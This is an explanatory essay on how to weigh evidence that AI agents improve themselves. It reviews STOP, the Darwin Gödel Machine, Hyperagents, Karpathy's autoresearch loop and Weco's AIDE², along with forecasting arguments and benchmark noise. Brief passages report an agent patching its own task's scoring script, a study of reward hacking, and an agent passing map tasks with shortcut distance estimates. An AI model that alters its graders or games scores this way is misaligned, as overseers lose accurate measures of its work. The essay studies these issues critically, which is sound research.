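# Judging evidence for AI-driven self-improvement from small-scale agent experiments

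## What would a small experiment have to show to be evidence of self-improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The idea dates back to the 1950s, and working attempts to at least the early 1980s, when a program called EURISKO generated and tested changes to its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EURISKO depended heavily on its user to judge the results and discard the bad ones. Large language models have since made such attempts easier, and papers about them are now common. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) counted 173 preprints with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract by mid-October 2026, 106 of which had appeared since the first of September.

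Readers often take an agent's gains on a benchmark as evidence that AI will soon accelerate its own development. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to work for two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that the same changes gave an 11% speed-up on a larger but still fairly small model. Karpathy concluded that "All LLM frontier labs will do this", but acknowledged that the training code was only 630 lines long and that the work gets much more complex at scale. Kahn added that the agent was tuning a different and much simpler model, not itself. By contrast, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that years of attempts to have AI train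 AI, including Karpathy's, have produced minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

A more careful version of the inference rests on many results at once. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses a "mosaic" of benchmarks to support his estimate of a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In one benchmark, MLE-Bench, agents compete offline in 75 past machine-learning contests, and the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Clark concedes that each benchmark has its own flaws and relies mainly on the trend they have in common. Combining benchmarks helps with flaws peculiar to one of them but not with a gap they share, and most of Clark's benchmarks measure how well a system carries out a research task that somebody else has set.

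### The links in the inference

To get from a benchmark gain to self-accelerating AI development, a reader has to accept six things:

1. The gain is real. The final system is better than the initial one, and did not merely have a lucky measurement.
2. The loop of repeated changes caused the gain, and the same money spent in a simpler way would not have bought it.
3. The gain extends beyond the test that guided the changes.
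4. The improver improved: the part of the system that proposes changes got better at proposing them.
5. The effect holds at frontier scale, where a single training run can cost far more than the whole experiment did.
6. The effect speeds up a whole company's research, and not only the task that the agent performed.

If each of the six links in such a chain has an 80% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier links hold, the whole chain has about a 26% chance. The last link is easy to underrate, because if the automated task takes up a tenth of a company's research time, an agent that does it instantly makes the company's research overall only about 11% faster.

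If one link fails, the experiment no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, because AI may come to accelerate its own development by a route the experiment didn't test. Some weaker conclusions don't need every link. Karpathy's agent did not become a better researcher during its two days, but laboratories would still move faster if the method worked on their own code. Without an agent that gets better at research, though, the speedup would not compound.

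### A toy loop

Suppose a small firm has an agent that repairs broken computer programs. An agent is a language model plus the code around it, which is called the harness (or, in many papers, the scaffold). Ren and colleagues include prompts, memory, tools and control logic in the harness. In this example, the harness consists of a prompt, a tool for running programs, and a rule that allows three attempts per repair. Nobody retrains the model. The agent repairs 50 out of 100 broken programs.

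The firm now sets up an improvement loop. A second language model, the improver, reads the record of failures and proposes a change to the harness, such as an instruction to write a test before editing the code. The firm's script then runs the changed agent on the same 100 programs. If the agent repairs more of them than the best version so far, the script keeps the change and the next proposal builds on it. Otherwise, the script discards the change. A complete run of the loop consists of 20 proposals, after which the agent repairs 62 of the 100 programs. This score, which determines which changes are kept, is called the development score.

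Real systems work similarly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco that rewrites a research agent's code. It grades each version on a set of AI research tasks under a fixed dollar budget and keeps the version if its grade beats the best so far.

The toy agent's rise from 50 to 62 repairs comes partly from better repair ability and partly from changes that happened to suit those 100 programs. To separate the two, the firm has kept back held-out data, another 100 programs that played no part in choosing the changes. The original agent repairs 50 of these and the final agent repairs 57. An evaluation on held-out tasks is an audit if its grader is also independent of the one that guided the loop.

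Chance affects both the loop run and the test of the finished agent. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent may repair 48 programs one day and 53 the next. A seed is a setting of those random choices, and "three seeds" means three repetitions that differ only by chance. If the firm tests its finished agent with five seeds, it learns how consistent that one agent is. It can learn whether the loop tends to produce good agents or did so only once by repeating the entire loop run, say five times, from the original harness. This costs far more, but there is no other way to find out.

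The gain also depends on the baseline, which is the agent the firm compares the new one with. The original agent is the obvious baseline but a lenient one, because the loop has since spent, say, $500 trying to improve it. A budget-matched comparison gives a simpler method the same $500. For example, that method could generate unrelated variants of the original prompt until the money runs out, then keep the best one. If that variant also scores 57 on the held-out programs, building each change on the previous ones contributed nothing to the gain.

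Finally, an ablation removes or freezes one component to estimate what it contributes. The final harness contains the test-writing instruction, a longer memory and a new retry rule. The firm deletes the instruction, runs the agent again and sees held-out repairs fall from 57 to 51. The instruction appears to account for six of the seven points gained, at least when the other two changes are present.

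### Five claims that come apart

Chen and colleagues distinguish five things a firm could mean by announcing that its AI improves itself. One is a product claim, about the final system, and the other four are process claims, about how the improvement loop behaves. Testing two of the process claims requires a richer toy experiment, in which the loop is allowed to rewrite the improver's instructions as well as the agent's harness.

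| Claim | What it asserts | In the toy loop |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system outperforms the initial one in an audit, with the same evaluation budget | Held-out repairs go from 50 to 57 |
| Accumulation | Audited performance rises across the rounds whose changes the loop kept | Successive audits give 50, 52, 55 and 57 |
| Repeatability | New loop runs from the same start also produce gains | Five loop runs end at 55, 56, 57, 57 and 58 |
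| Better improver | Given identical starting systems and equal budgets, a later improver turns out better systems than an earlier one does | Starting from the original harness, the old improver reaches 57 and the new one 61 |
| Compounding | The gains in the improver themselves grow over time | Each new improver beats the one before it by a wider margin: one program, then two, then four |

Chen and colleagues call the claims "distinct rather than nested", and small changes to the toy example show why. Suppose the third proposal gives the agent a working debugger and the other 19 do nothing. Held-out repairs jump from 50 to 57 and stay there, so the product is better but the gains haven't accumulated. If the firm reruns the loop, the improver may find the debugger every time, which makes the gain repeatable but still a single jump. Or it may never find it again, which leaves the firm with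 a better agent from an unreliable process. Gains can also accumulate in one run without being repeatable, as when one run climbs steadily through 50, 52, 55 and 57 but four reruns finish where they started.

None of these cases involves a better improver. An improver that never changes but has a good stock of ideas will try them one after another, and the audited score will rise until the ideas run out. This may happen in every loop run. Chen and colleagues remark that many useful systems work this way.

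An improver can also get better while the product gets worse. Suppose that in round 10 the loop rewrites the improver's instructions so that it reads the whole error log before proposing anything. In round 15 the loop accepts a change that damages the tool for running programs, because the change got a lucky development score. The final agent repairs 49 held-out programs, one fewer than the original. Yet if the later and earlier improvers each start from the original harness and make 20 new proposals, the later one may produce an agent that repairs 61 programs and the earlier one an agent that repairs 57. The firm can find this out only by running that comparison, called a same-start test. Few papers include one, although Chen and colleagues prove that under some conditions no number of ordinary loop runs can replace it.

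Gains from a better improver do not always compound. The second version of the improver may beat the original by four programs, the third may beat the second by one, and the fourth may add nothing. In that case, self-improvement occurred but then stopped. The agent's score can also fail to show compounding, because it flattens once the agent repairs 98 of 100 programs, no matter how good the improver has become.

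AIDE² provides good evidence that its loop produced a better agent, but not that the new agent was better at improving agents. On four benchmarks outside the loop, the best discovered agent matched or beat a research agent that humans had engineered over two years. However, that human-engineered agent, unchanged, made the improvements throughout the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues replaced it with a discovered agent, the discovered agent kept producing accepted changes, but they could not distinguish the two agents' performance in that role. They attribute this to noise in both loops and the prohibitive cost of running more seeds.

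The title of their paper nonetheless refers to recursive self-improvement, because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) count improvement as recursive only if gains strengthen the capacity to produce later gains, so repeated optimization alone does not qualify. ABC News found that AI companies also disagree, with some using the term for any feedback from AI into model development and others only for a fully autonomous process. A headline about recursive self-improvement can therefore be based on any of the five claims.

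Clark's evidence includes one series that does compare improvers. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The later models are clearly better at improving that code, but Anthropic's staff directed the development of each model, so the series does not show a system that made itself a better improver.

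All five claims are also only about the experiment. Even if a loop compounds in the laboratory, other evidence is needed to show whether it would compound at frontier scale or how it would affect the pace of a whole company's research.

### Why the recursive claims matter to forecasters

The argument for why a better improver matters comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Many people have questioned this, since a machine may design a better successor and still find each further step harder than the last.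 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) therefore recast the issue as one of returns, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement produces. It uses the example of a pile of uranium in which each neutron produces, on average, *k* new ones. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

Current forecasts depend on the same threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) weighs the feedback from AI that improves AI software against the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. It concludes that the feedback is probably stronger, in which case far more capable systems could follow within months without additional computer hardware. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure. They use a number *r*, defined so that doubling the research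 input multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2 to the power *r*. Progress is self-reinforcing only if *r* exceeds 1. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, but adjusting for scarce computing power cuts them to about a third of their original values, all below 1.

Evidence that a system has become better at making improvements bears on this dispute, and evidence that its gains compound bears on it most. A better product does not, because a system whose ability to make improvements stays fixed can also produce one. Small experiments are poorly suited to providing the evidence needed. Suppose the first round of self-improvement gains 10 points on a scale without a ceiling, and each later round gains *k* times as much as the round before. The total never passes 200 points if *k* = 0.95, but grows without limit if *k* = 1.05. After three rounds the totals are 28.5 and 31.5, and random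 variation in a small benchmark can easily hide a three-point difference.

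## What have the best-known experiments done and found?

The best-known experiments test whether a loop of automatic changes can improve a simple agent. This is a more basic question than the value of *k*, which none of them tries to estimate. The experiments differ most in what the loop may change.

Ren and colleagues divide self-improving agents into two groups. Some train the language model further, which is slow but lasting. Others edit only the harness around the model, which is quicker and easier to undo. Programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves are an older example of improvement by training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that these programs became superhuman even though people had designed the learning algorithm and it never changed. A system can therefore train itself to a very high level without getting better at improving itself.

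Many agents do neither of these things and improve something else, such as a piece of software or, in Karpathy's case, a separate small model. The AI researcher Richard Socher calls this autoresearch and does not count it as full recursive self-improvement, according to AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE² all edit the harness around the model that drives the agent. They don't retrain the model itself, so its abilities limit how much the agent can improve.

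### Loops that rewrite their own code

The simplest of these systems came first. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short improver that takes a piece of code and a function for scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. To score an improver, they ran it on practice tasks and averaged the results. If û stands for that average and *L* for the language model, each round computes

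*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The current improver searches for a version of itself that does better on the practice tasks, and whatever it returns becomes the improver for the next round. GPT-4, the practice tasks and the limits on model calls stay fixed.

For practice, the improver worked on programs that solve a puzzle about strings of ten zeros and ones. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain positions hold an odd or even number of ones. The program is given labeled strings, a few of them mislabeled, and has to predict the labels of new ones. Zelikman and colleagues completed five runs of the loop with GPT-4. Average performance on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds, and an improver from one run also beat the original on five other kinds of task. GPT-4 had rewritten the improver to use established search methods, such as keeping several of the best versions instead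 of one.

The result depended heavily on the model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only three of 25 runs of the loop improved by at least 3%. Even with GPT-4, Zelikman and colleagues did not believe the resulting harnesses were better than those that experts build by hand.

STOP keeps a single improver, so one bad rewrite can spoil every later round. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by keeping an archive of agents. The name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite on a coding benchmark.

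The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, built from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, so later rounds can build on it. The system cannot change the language model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

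After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, where an agent makes requested changes to existing Python projects, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

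The SWE-bench figure is a development score, because it comes from the same tasks the loop used to compare agents, but there is good evidence that the improvement was real. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, almost as high as the agent the loop had developed on Polyglot itself. The improvement also held when they switched to a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the starting agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the discovered agent solved 59.5%.

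A human engineer might have made the changes behind these gains. For example, the starting agent could view or replace only whole files, while the improved version could view selected lines and replace a single string. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model pick the best. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call "significant API costs" (fees for using the model). They show only one run on each benchmark, which is weak evidence of how much a second run would have improved the agent.

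The Darwin Gödel Machine is supposed to improve recursively because rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that becomes better at coding should also become better at rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a key assumption. It is hard to apply outside coding, since there is no reason to expect that an agent that learns to write better poetry will get better at editing its own code.

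*Hyperagents*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, addresses this problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure turned the record of failures into an instruction for the next rewrite. A hyperagent combines the part that performs the task and the part that proposes changes in a single program, and it may edit all of that program. The language model, the tasks, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, more than in most experiments of this kind, and reported medians with 95% confidence intervals.

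One task was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. After 100 rounds, the median score on held-out papers had risen from 0 to 0.71, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.75. The rise from 0 overstates the improvement because the first agent's answers were in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. A reviewing agent that other researchers had built by hand scored 0.63, which is within the interval.

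In the same loop runs, the agents also wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a learning robot's behaviour. They practised on getting a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward, and the held-out test was to get it to raise its body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.06 to 0.372. A reward function that used the test's own height measure scored 0.348, because it tends to produce a robot that stands tall, whereas the best agents found rewards that made it jump.

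An editable improver did not produce clearly better results than a well-designed fixed one. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the two new tasks by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.348, which were not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' scores. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. The new design did save people the work of adapting the improver to each field.

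Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that the improvers themselves had got better. They took improvers from the finished runs and tested them in a new field, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each improver had 50 rounds to improve the same simple agent. The transferred improvers produced a median gain of 0.62, and the original improver produced none. The simple agent again began at zero because of its output format, so the original improver may have failed mainly because it didn't fix the format. When the improvers could keep changing themselves and had 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not significant. The transferred improvers had a useful early advantage, but these runs do not show that it would last.

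### An agent that improves a different model

Karpathy's autoresearch loop is the simplest of the well-known designs. A person writes instructions in a text file, and the agent edits one other file, which contains the design of a small language model and the code that trains it. According to techntrek (2026), the agent may not change the data preparation or the evaluation, or install new software. AI Engineer adds that these rules are instructions to the agent and do not prove that any access control enforces them.

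Every experiment trains the small model for exactly five minutes, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. The agent then measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it has not seen, which is lower for models that predict text well. The agent keeps a change if this number falls and otherwise tries something else. The time limit makes experiments comparable, but it also favours changes that improve the model quickly.

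The agent searched for changes using a 12-layer model, and those changes gave an 11% speed-up on a 24-layer one. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026), they cut the time the larger model needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. On the nanochat leaderboard, which tracks this training time, earlier work on the same code had cut it from 3.04 hours on January 29 to 2.76 on February 5, mainly through a change of number format and larger batches of data. The agent saved about as much time as that week of tuning, but it started from code that was already much faster.

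Critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, a set of methods for automatically tuning models that large companies had used for years. According to Kahn, Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because they had no language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. A second round of autoresearch partly supports his answer. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that it cut the training time further, from 1.80 hours to 1.65, and that the agent had written new code for the model's architecture as well as adjusting settings. However, Karpathy had first told the agent to look for ideas in another project devoted to fast training, and the agent then chose what to borrow and made it work.

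The second round started from the results of the first, so its success is some evidence that the method had not run out of improvements. The two rounds don't show how often a fresh run from the original code would do as well. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, also tried the method on a model for internal company data and got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments overnight.

### AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites research agents

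Weco's AIDE², from September 2026, combines the two ideas. It changes an agent's harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but the agent's job resembles that of Karpathy's agent. All five authors work at Weco, which sells AI research agents, so they have a commercial interest in a good result. Their main baseline is Weco's own human-engineered production agent.

The system consists of an inner loop, in which a research agent works on its tasks, and an outer loop, in which another agent rewrites the research agent. One cycle goes as follows:

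1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best version so far.
2. The rewritten agent receives a set of research tasks. On each one, it edits some existing code, runs it, sees a public score and tries again.
3. It stops when it has spent a fixed number of dollars on that task. The budget covers both the language model and the computing time for running its solutions.
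4. The agent hands in one solution, and a script scores it on data that the agent has never seen.
5. The script runs each task several times and averages the hidden scores. The average over all tasks is the agent's private grade.
6. If the private grade beats the best so far, the rewritten agent becomes the version that the outer agent edits next. If not, the old version stays.

The tasks involve training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for contest-style optimization problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Every version of the research agent gets the same budget, so a new version cannot score higher just by using a larger one. The outer loop may rewrite nearly everything about the research agent, including its memory and its method for choosing which solution to improve next. The outer agent, the tasks, the budgets, the rule for accepting a rewrite and the models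 stay fixed. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agent ran on Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

Srikanth and colleagues had good reason to separate the public scores from the private grade, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed had beaten the current best version on the public scores. A loop that relied only on those scores would have accepted many of these rewrites. The private grade is still a development score because the outer loop uses it to choose among agents.

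The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent scored 0.749, so more than half of the rise was catching up with an agent Weco already had. The starting agent had plenty of room to improve because it was a version of AIDE, an earlier Weco agent, without the parts designed specifically for machine learning.

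Srikanth and colleagues did two more complete runs, which produced two and four accepted rewrites. All three runs produced some, which is evidence that the gains are repeatable. But the run they describe in detail produced the most, and they tested only agents from that run on outside benchmarks.

Those tests are the strongest part of the evidence because the four benchmarks were not used to choose the rewrites. They compare the starting agent, the best version after 47 steps, the final version from step 85 and the human-engineered agent. In the table, the number after each ± sign is one standard error, which indicates how much the average would typically vary if somebody repeated the test. The seeds are repeated tests of the finished agents, not new runs of the loop. Higher scores are better.

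| Benchmark | Tasks and seeds | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests with long optimization problems | 10 tasks, 10 seeds each | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning contests | 22 tasks, 3 seeds each | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: problems in machine-learning research code, % improvement | 18 tasks, 3 seeds each | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
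| WeatherBench 2: improving a physics-based weather model | 1 task, 3 seeds | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beats the starting agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is almost eight standard errors on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent is a weak baseline there because it does no better than the starting agent. The lead is about one standard error on MLE-Bench, and the two agents score about the same on FML-Bench.

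The weather result is the most surprising because the loop had never included a task of that kind. Both discovered agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the human-engineered agent each found something comparable at most once in three. The difference in reliability is large, but it comes from a single task.

The table also shows that most of the improvement on outside benchmarks had arrived by step 47. The loop accepted two more rewrites after that, but they brought a clear further gain only on ALE-Bench. The private grade kept rising, so it made the later rounds look better than MLE-Bench, FML-Bench or WeatherBench 2 did.

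Changes in the agent's code may explain the gains. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from one early draft. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and favours those that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution under a different strategy.

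Another change shortened the prompts. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into most of its prompts, which grew until some runs exceeded the model's limit and stopped early. The final agent uses a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were about seven times smaller on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. When the budget is set in dollars, shorter prompts allow more attempts. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a wasteful feature of the starting agent, and the next such correction may be harder to find. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components drive the performance.

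One accepted change affected more than the agent. The scoring script for one task gave up on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised the private grade without making the agent a better researcher. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem. Srikanth and colleagues also found that the final agent was less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

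The new harness also raised the scores of models that the loop had not used. With a larger budget of $20 per task on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting harness. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and for Fable 5 the difference between the two harnesses was within one standard error. On some tasks, then, a weaker model in a better harness can outscore a stronger model in a poor one.

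Srikanth and colleagues do not give the total cost of the main run, but testing a single finished agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 can cost up to $875, not including the cost of producing new rewrites. Cost also limited the number of seeds in their "ignition test", an inconclusive trial that used a discovered agent as the improver.

### The designs side by side

In all of these experiments, people chose the tasks and the language model. Only STOP's main experiments let the loop rewrite the rule for keeping a change, because that rule is part of the improver's code.

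| System | What the loop may edit | What stays fixed | When a change survives | Loop runs | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP, by Zelikman and colleagues | The improver's code | Model, practice tasks, call limits | The current improver picks it by its score on practice tasks | 5 with GPT-4 | GPT-4 "is capable of writing code that can call itself to improve itself" |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues | The coding agent's code | Model, benchmark, archive rules | The new agent runs and can still edit code | 1 shown per benchmark, 80 rounds each | The system "becomes better at both solving coding tasks and making future self-improvements" |
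| Hyperagents, by Zhang and colleagues | The code of both the agent and the improver | Model, tasks, evaluation, choice of parents | The new agent joins the archive after evaluation | 5 per method, 80 to 200 rounds for the full system | "meta-level improvements transfer across domains and accumulate across runs" |
| Autoresearch, by Karpathy | The training code of a separate small model | Agent, data, evaluation, five-minute limit | The small model predicts unseen text better | 1, with a second round that continued it | Kahn quotes Karpathy: any metric that is cheap enough to evaluate "can be autoresearched by an agent swarm" |
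| AIDE², by Srikanth and colleagues | The research agent's code | Outer agent, models, tasks, budgets, acceptance rule | The private grade beats the best so far | 3, with 99 proposals in the main run | "an AI research agent can improve its own research efficiency through recursive self-improvement" |

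## How much of a reported gain could be luck?

The Darwin Gödel Machine had one complete run of its loop per benchmark, Karpathy's loop had one run in two rounds, and AIDE² had three runs. With so few runs, all of them could end well by chance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, met this problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed so much that they looked like the results of two different algorithms.

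Running more seeds helps only if they vary the sources of chance that affect results. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) compared several such sources in ordinary model training. Researchers usually vary the seed that sets a model's initial weights, but the random choice of training and test examples generally affected the results more. Using too few runs can also mislead a whole field. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) ran several algorithms 100 times per game on a set of Atari video games, and the conclusions often differed from those that simple averages had suggested. Chen and colleagues note that most published results of this kind were averages from only a few runs.

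### How much identical agents differ

Agents built on language models are noisy even when they don't try to improve. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a web-browsing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini three times on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of mock websites. The agent solved 54.8% of the tasks on average. It solved 65.4% at least once but only 43.3% all three times, so for about 22% of the tasks, the outcome changed between identical attempts.

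Those two figures are enough to estimate the noise in a total score. If the agent solves a task with probability *p*, three attempts will have mixed results with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), and the task adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number solved. Dividing 22.1% by three therefore gives an average variance of 0.074 per task. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the overall score is about 1 percentage point with 812 tasks, 1.2 points with 500 and 2.7 points with 100.

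SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, has 500 tasks. If coding agents are about as inconsistent as this browsing agent, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than two points about a quarter of the time. A published gain of two points from one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) trained an open coding agent that solves 49.5% of these tasks. To avoid mistaking luck for a real gain, it repeated its comparisons over several seeds and checked the results against the trend in performance as the training data grew.

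### When an agent learns from its own luck

Self-improvement can add to the noise, because a lucky or unlucky early result may change what the agent does later. Ye and colleagues tested two methods that give an agent a written memory. Agent Workflow Memory stores short procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from successes and failures, and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. In each run, the agent goes through the whole list of tasks once, adding to its memory as it goes.

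The map tasks in WebArena show how runs can diverge. When the map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a driving distance with the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on a globe. Some of these estimates passed, so the agent saved the method in its memory and used it again. The earlier the agent saved the method, the more often it retrieved it later.

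Ye and colleagues ran each condition three times on twelve groups of tasks from three benchmarks. They compared two methods with an agent that had no memory, which gives 24 comparisons. The standard deviation across runs was higher than the no-memory agent's in 17 of the 24, and more than 50% higher in 11 of those. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

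Each comparison is weak evidence on its own because three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation would have to rise more than sixfold for a single comparison to be statistically significant, and only one of the 24 met that threshold. The main evidence is the overall count of 17 increases, five decreases and two ties, but the comparisons are not independent because the two methods share the same baseline runs. The pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation in 7 of 12 comparisons with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. So memory may not always increase noise, but the noise was large with every model. With GPT-OSS-120B and ReasoningBank, for example, three runs on one group of tasks differed by up to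 13.2 points.

The gains were small by comparison. The average WebArena score was 1.5 points higher with ReasoningBank (56.3% compared with 54.8%). If the method had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 23% of the time (*p* = 0.23). After three more runs of each agent, the gain was about 1.4 points and the *p*-value was 0.07, still above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The method may well help a little, but six runs were too few to establish that it does.

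Repeating a run can miss variation caused by task order if every repetition uses the same order. Earlier studies of these methods, and the runs above, all used the benchmark's default order. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of those after the 150th. The default order therefore happened to let an agent with memory learn from successes on easier tasks before it reached the harder ones.

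When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% in one order and 50.7% in another. On average, it scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory had similar losses. But on VisualWebArena, where tasks also require the agent to understand images, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead of the agent without memory in both shuffled orders. Two shuffles are too few to estimate the average over all possible orders well. Even so, changing the order moved ReasoningBank's WebArena score by about six points, four times its gain in the default order. Repeating the runs in the default order would not have revealed this.

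Ye and colleagues traced part of the loss to vague instructions. For instance, the agent kept saving advice to use programming interfaces, although it could only operate a browser. Better feedback and clearer instructions for writing memories raised the score in the first shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still below the score without memory.

### Which part of the experiment to repeat

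"Three seeds" can refer to very different experiments, depending on what the researchers repeated. In a system such as AIDE², chance affects the results at three levels.

| What varies | Example | What to repeat | What the repetitions describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | The same solution gets a different score | The scoring | One solution |
| Search within a task | The same agent tries other ideas and hands in another solution | The finished agent's work on the task | One finished agent |
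| The whole loop | The improver proposes other changes and ends with another agent | The entire loop run | The improvement method |

Suppose a team completes *R* loop runs and tests each final agent *m* times. If the three sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score is

σ²(loop) / *R* + [σ²(search) + σ²(grading)] / (*R* × *m*)

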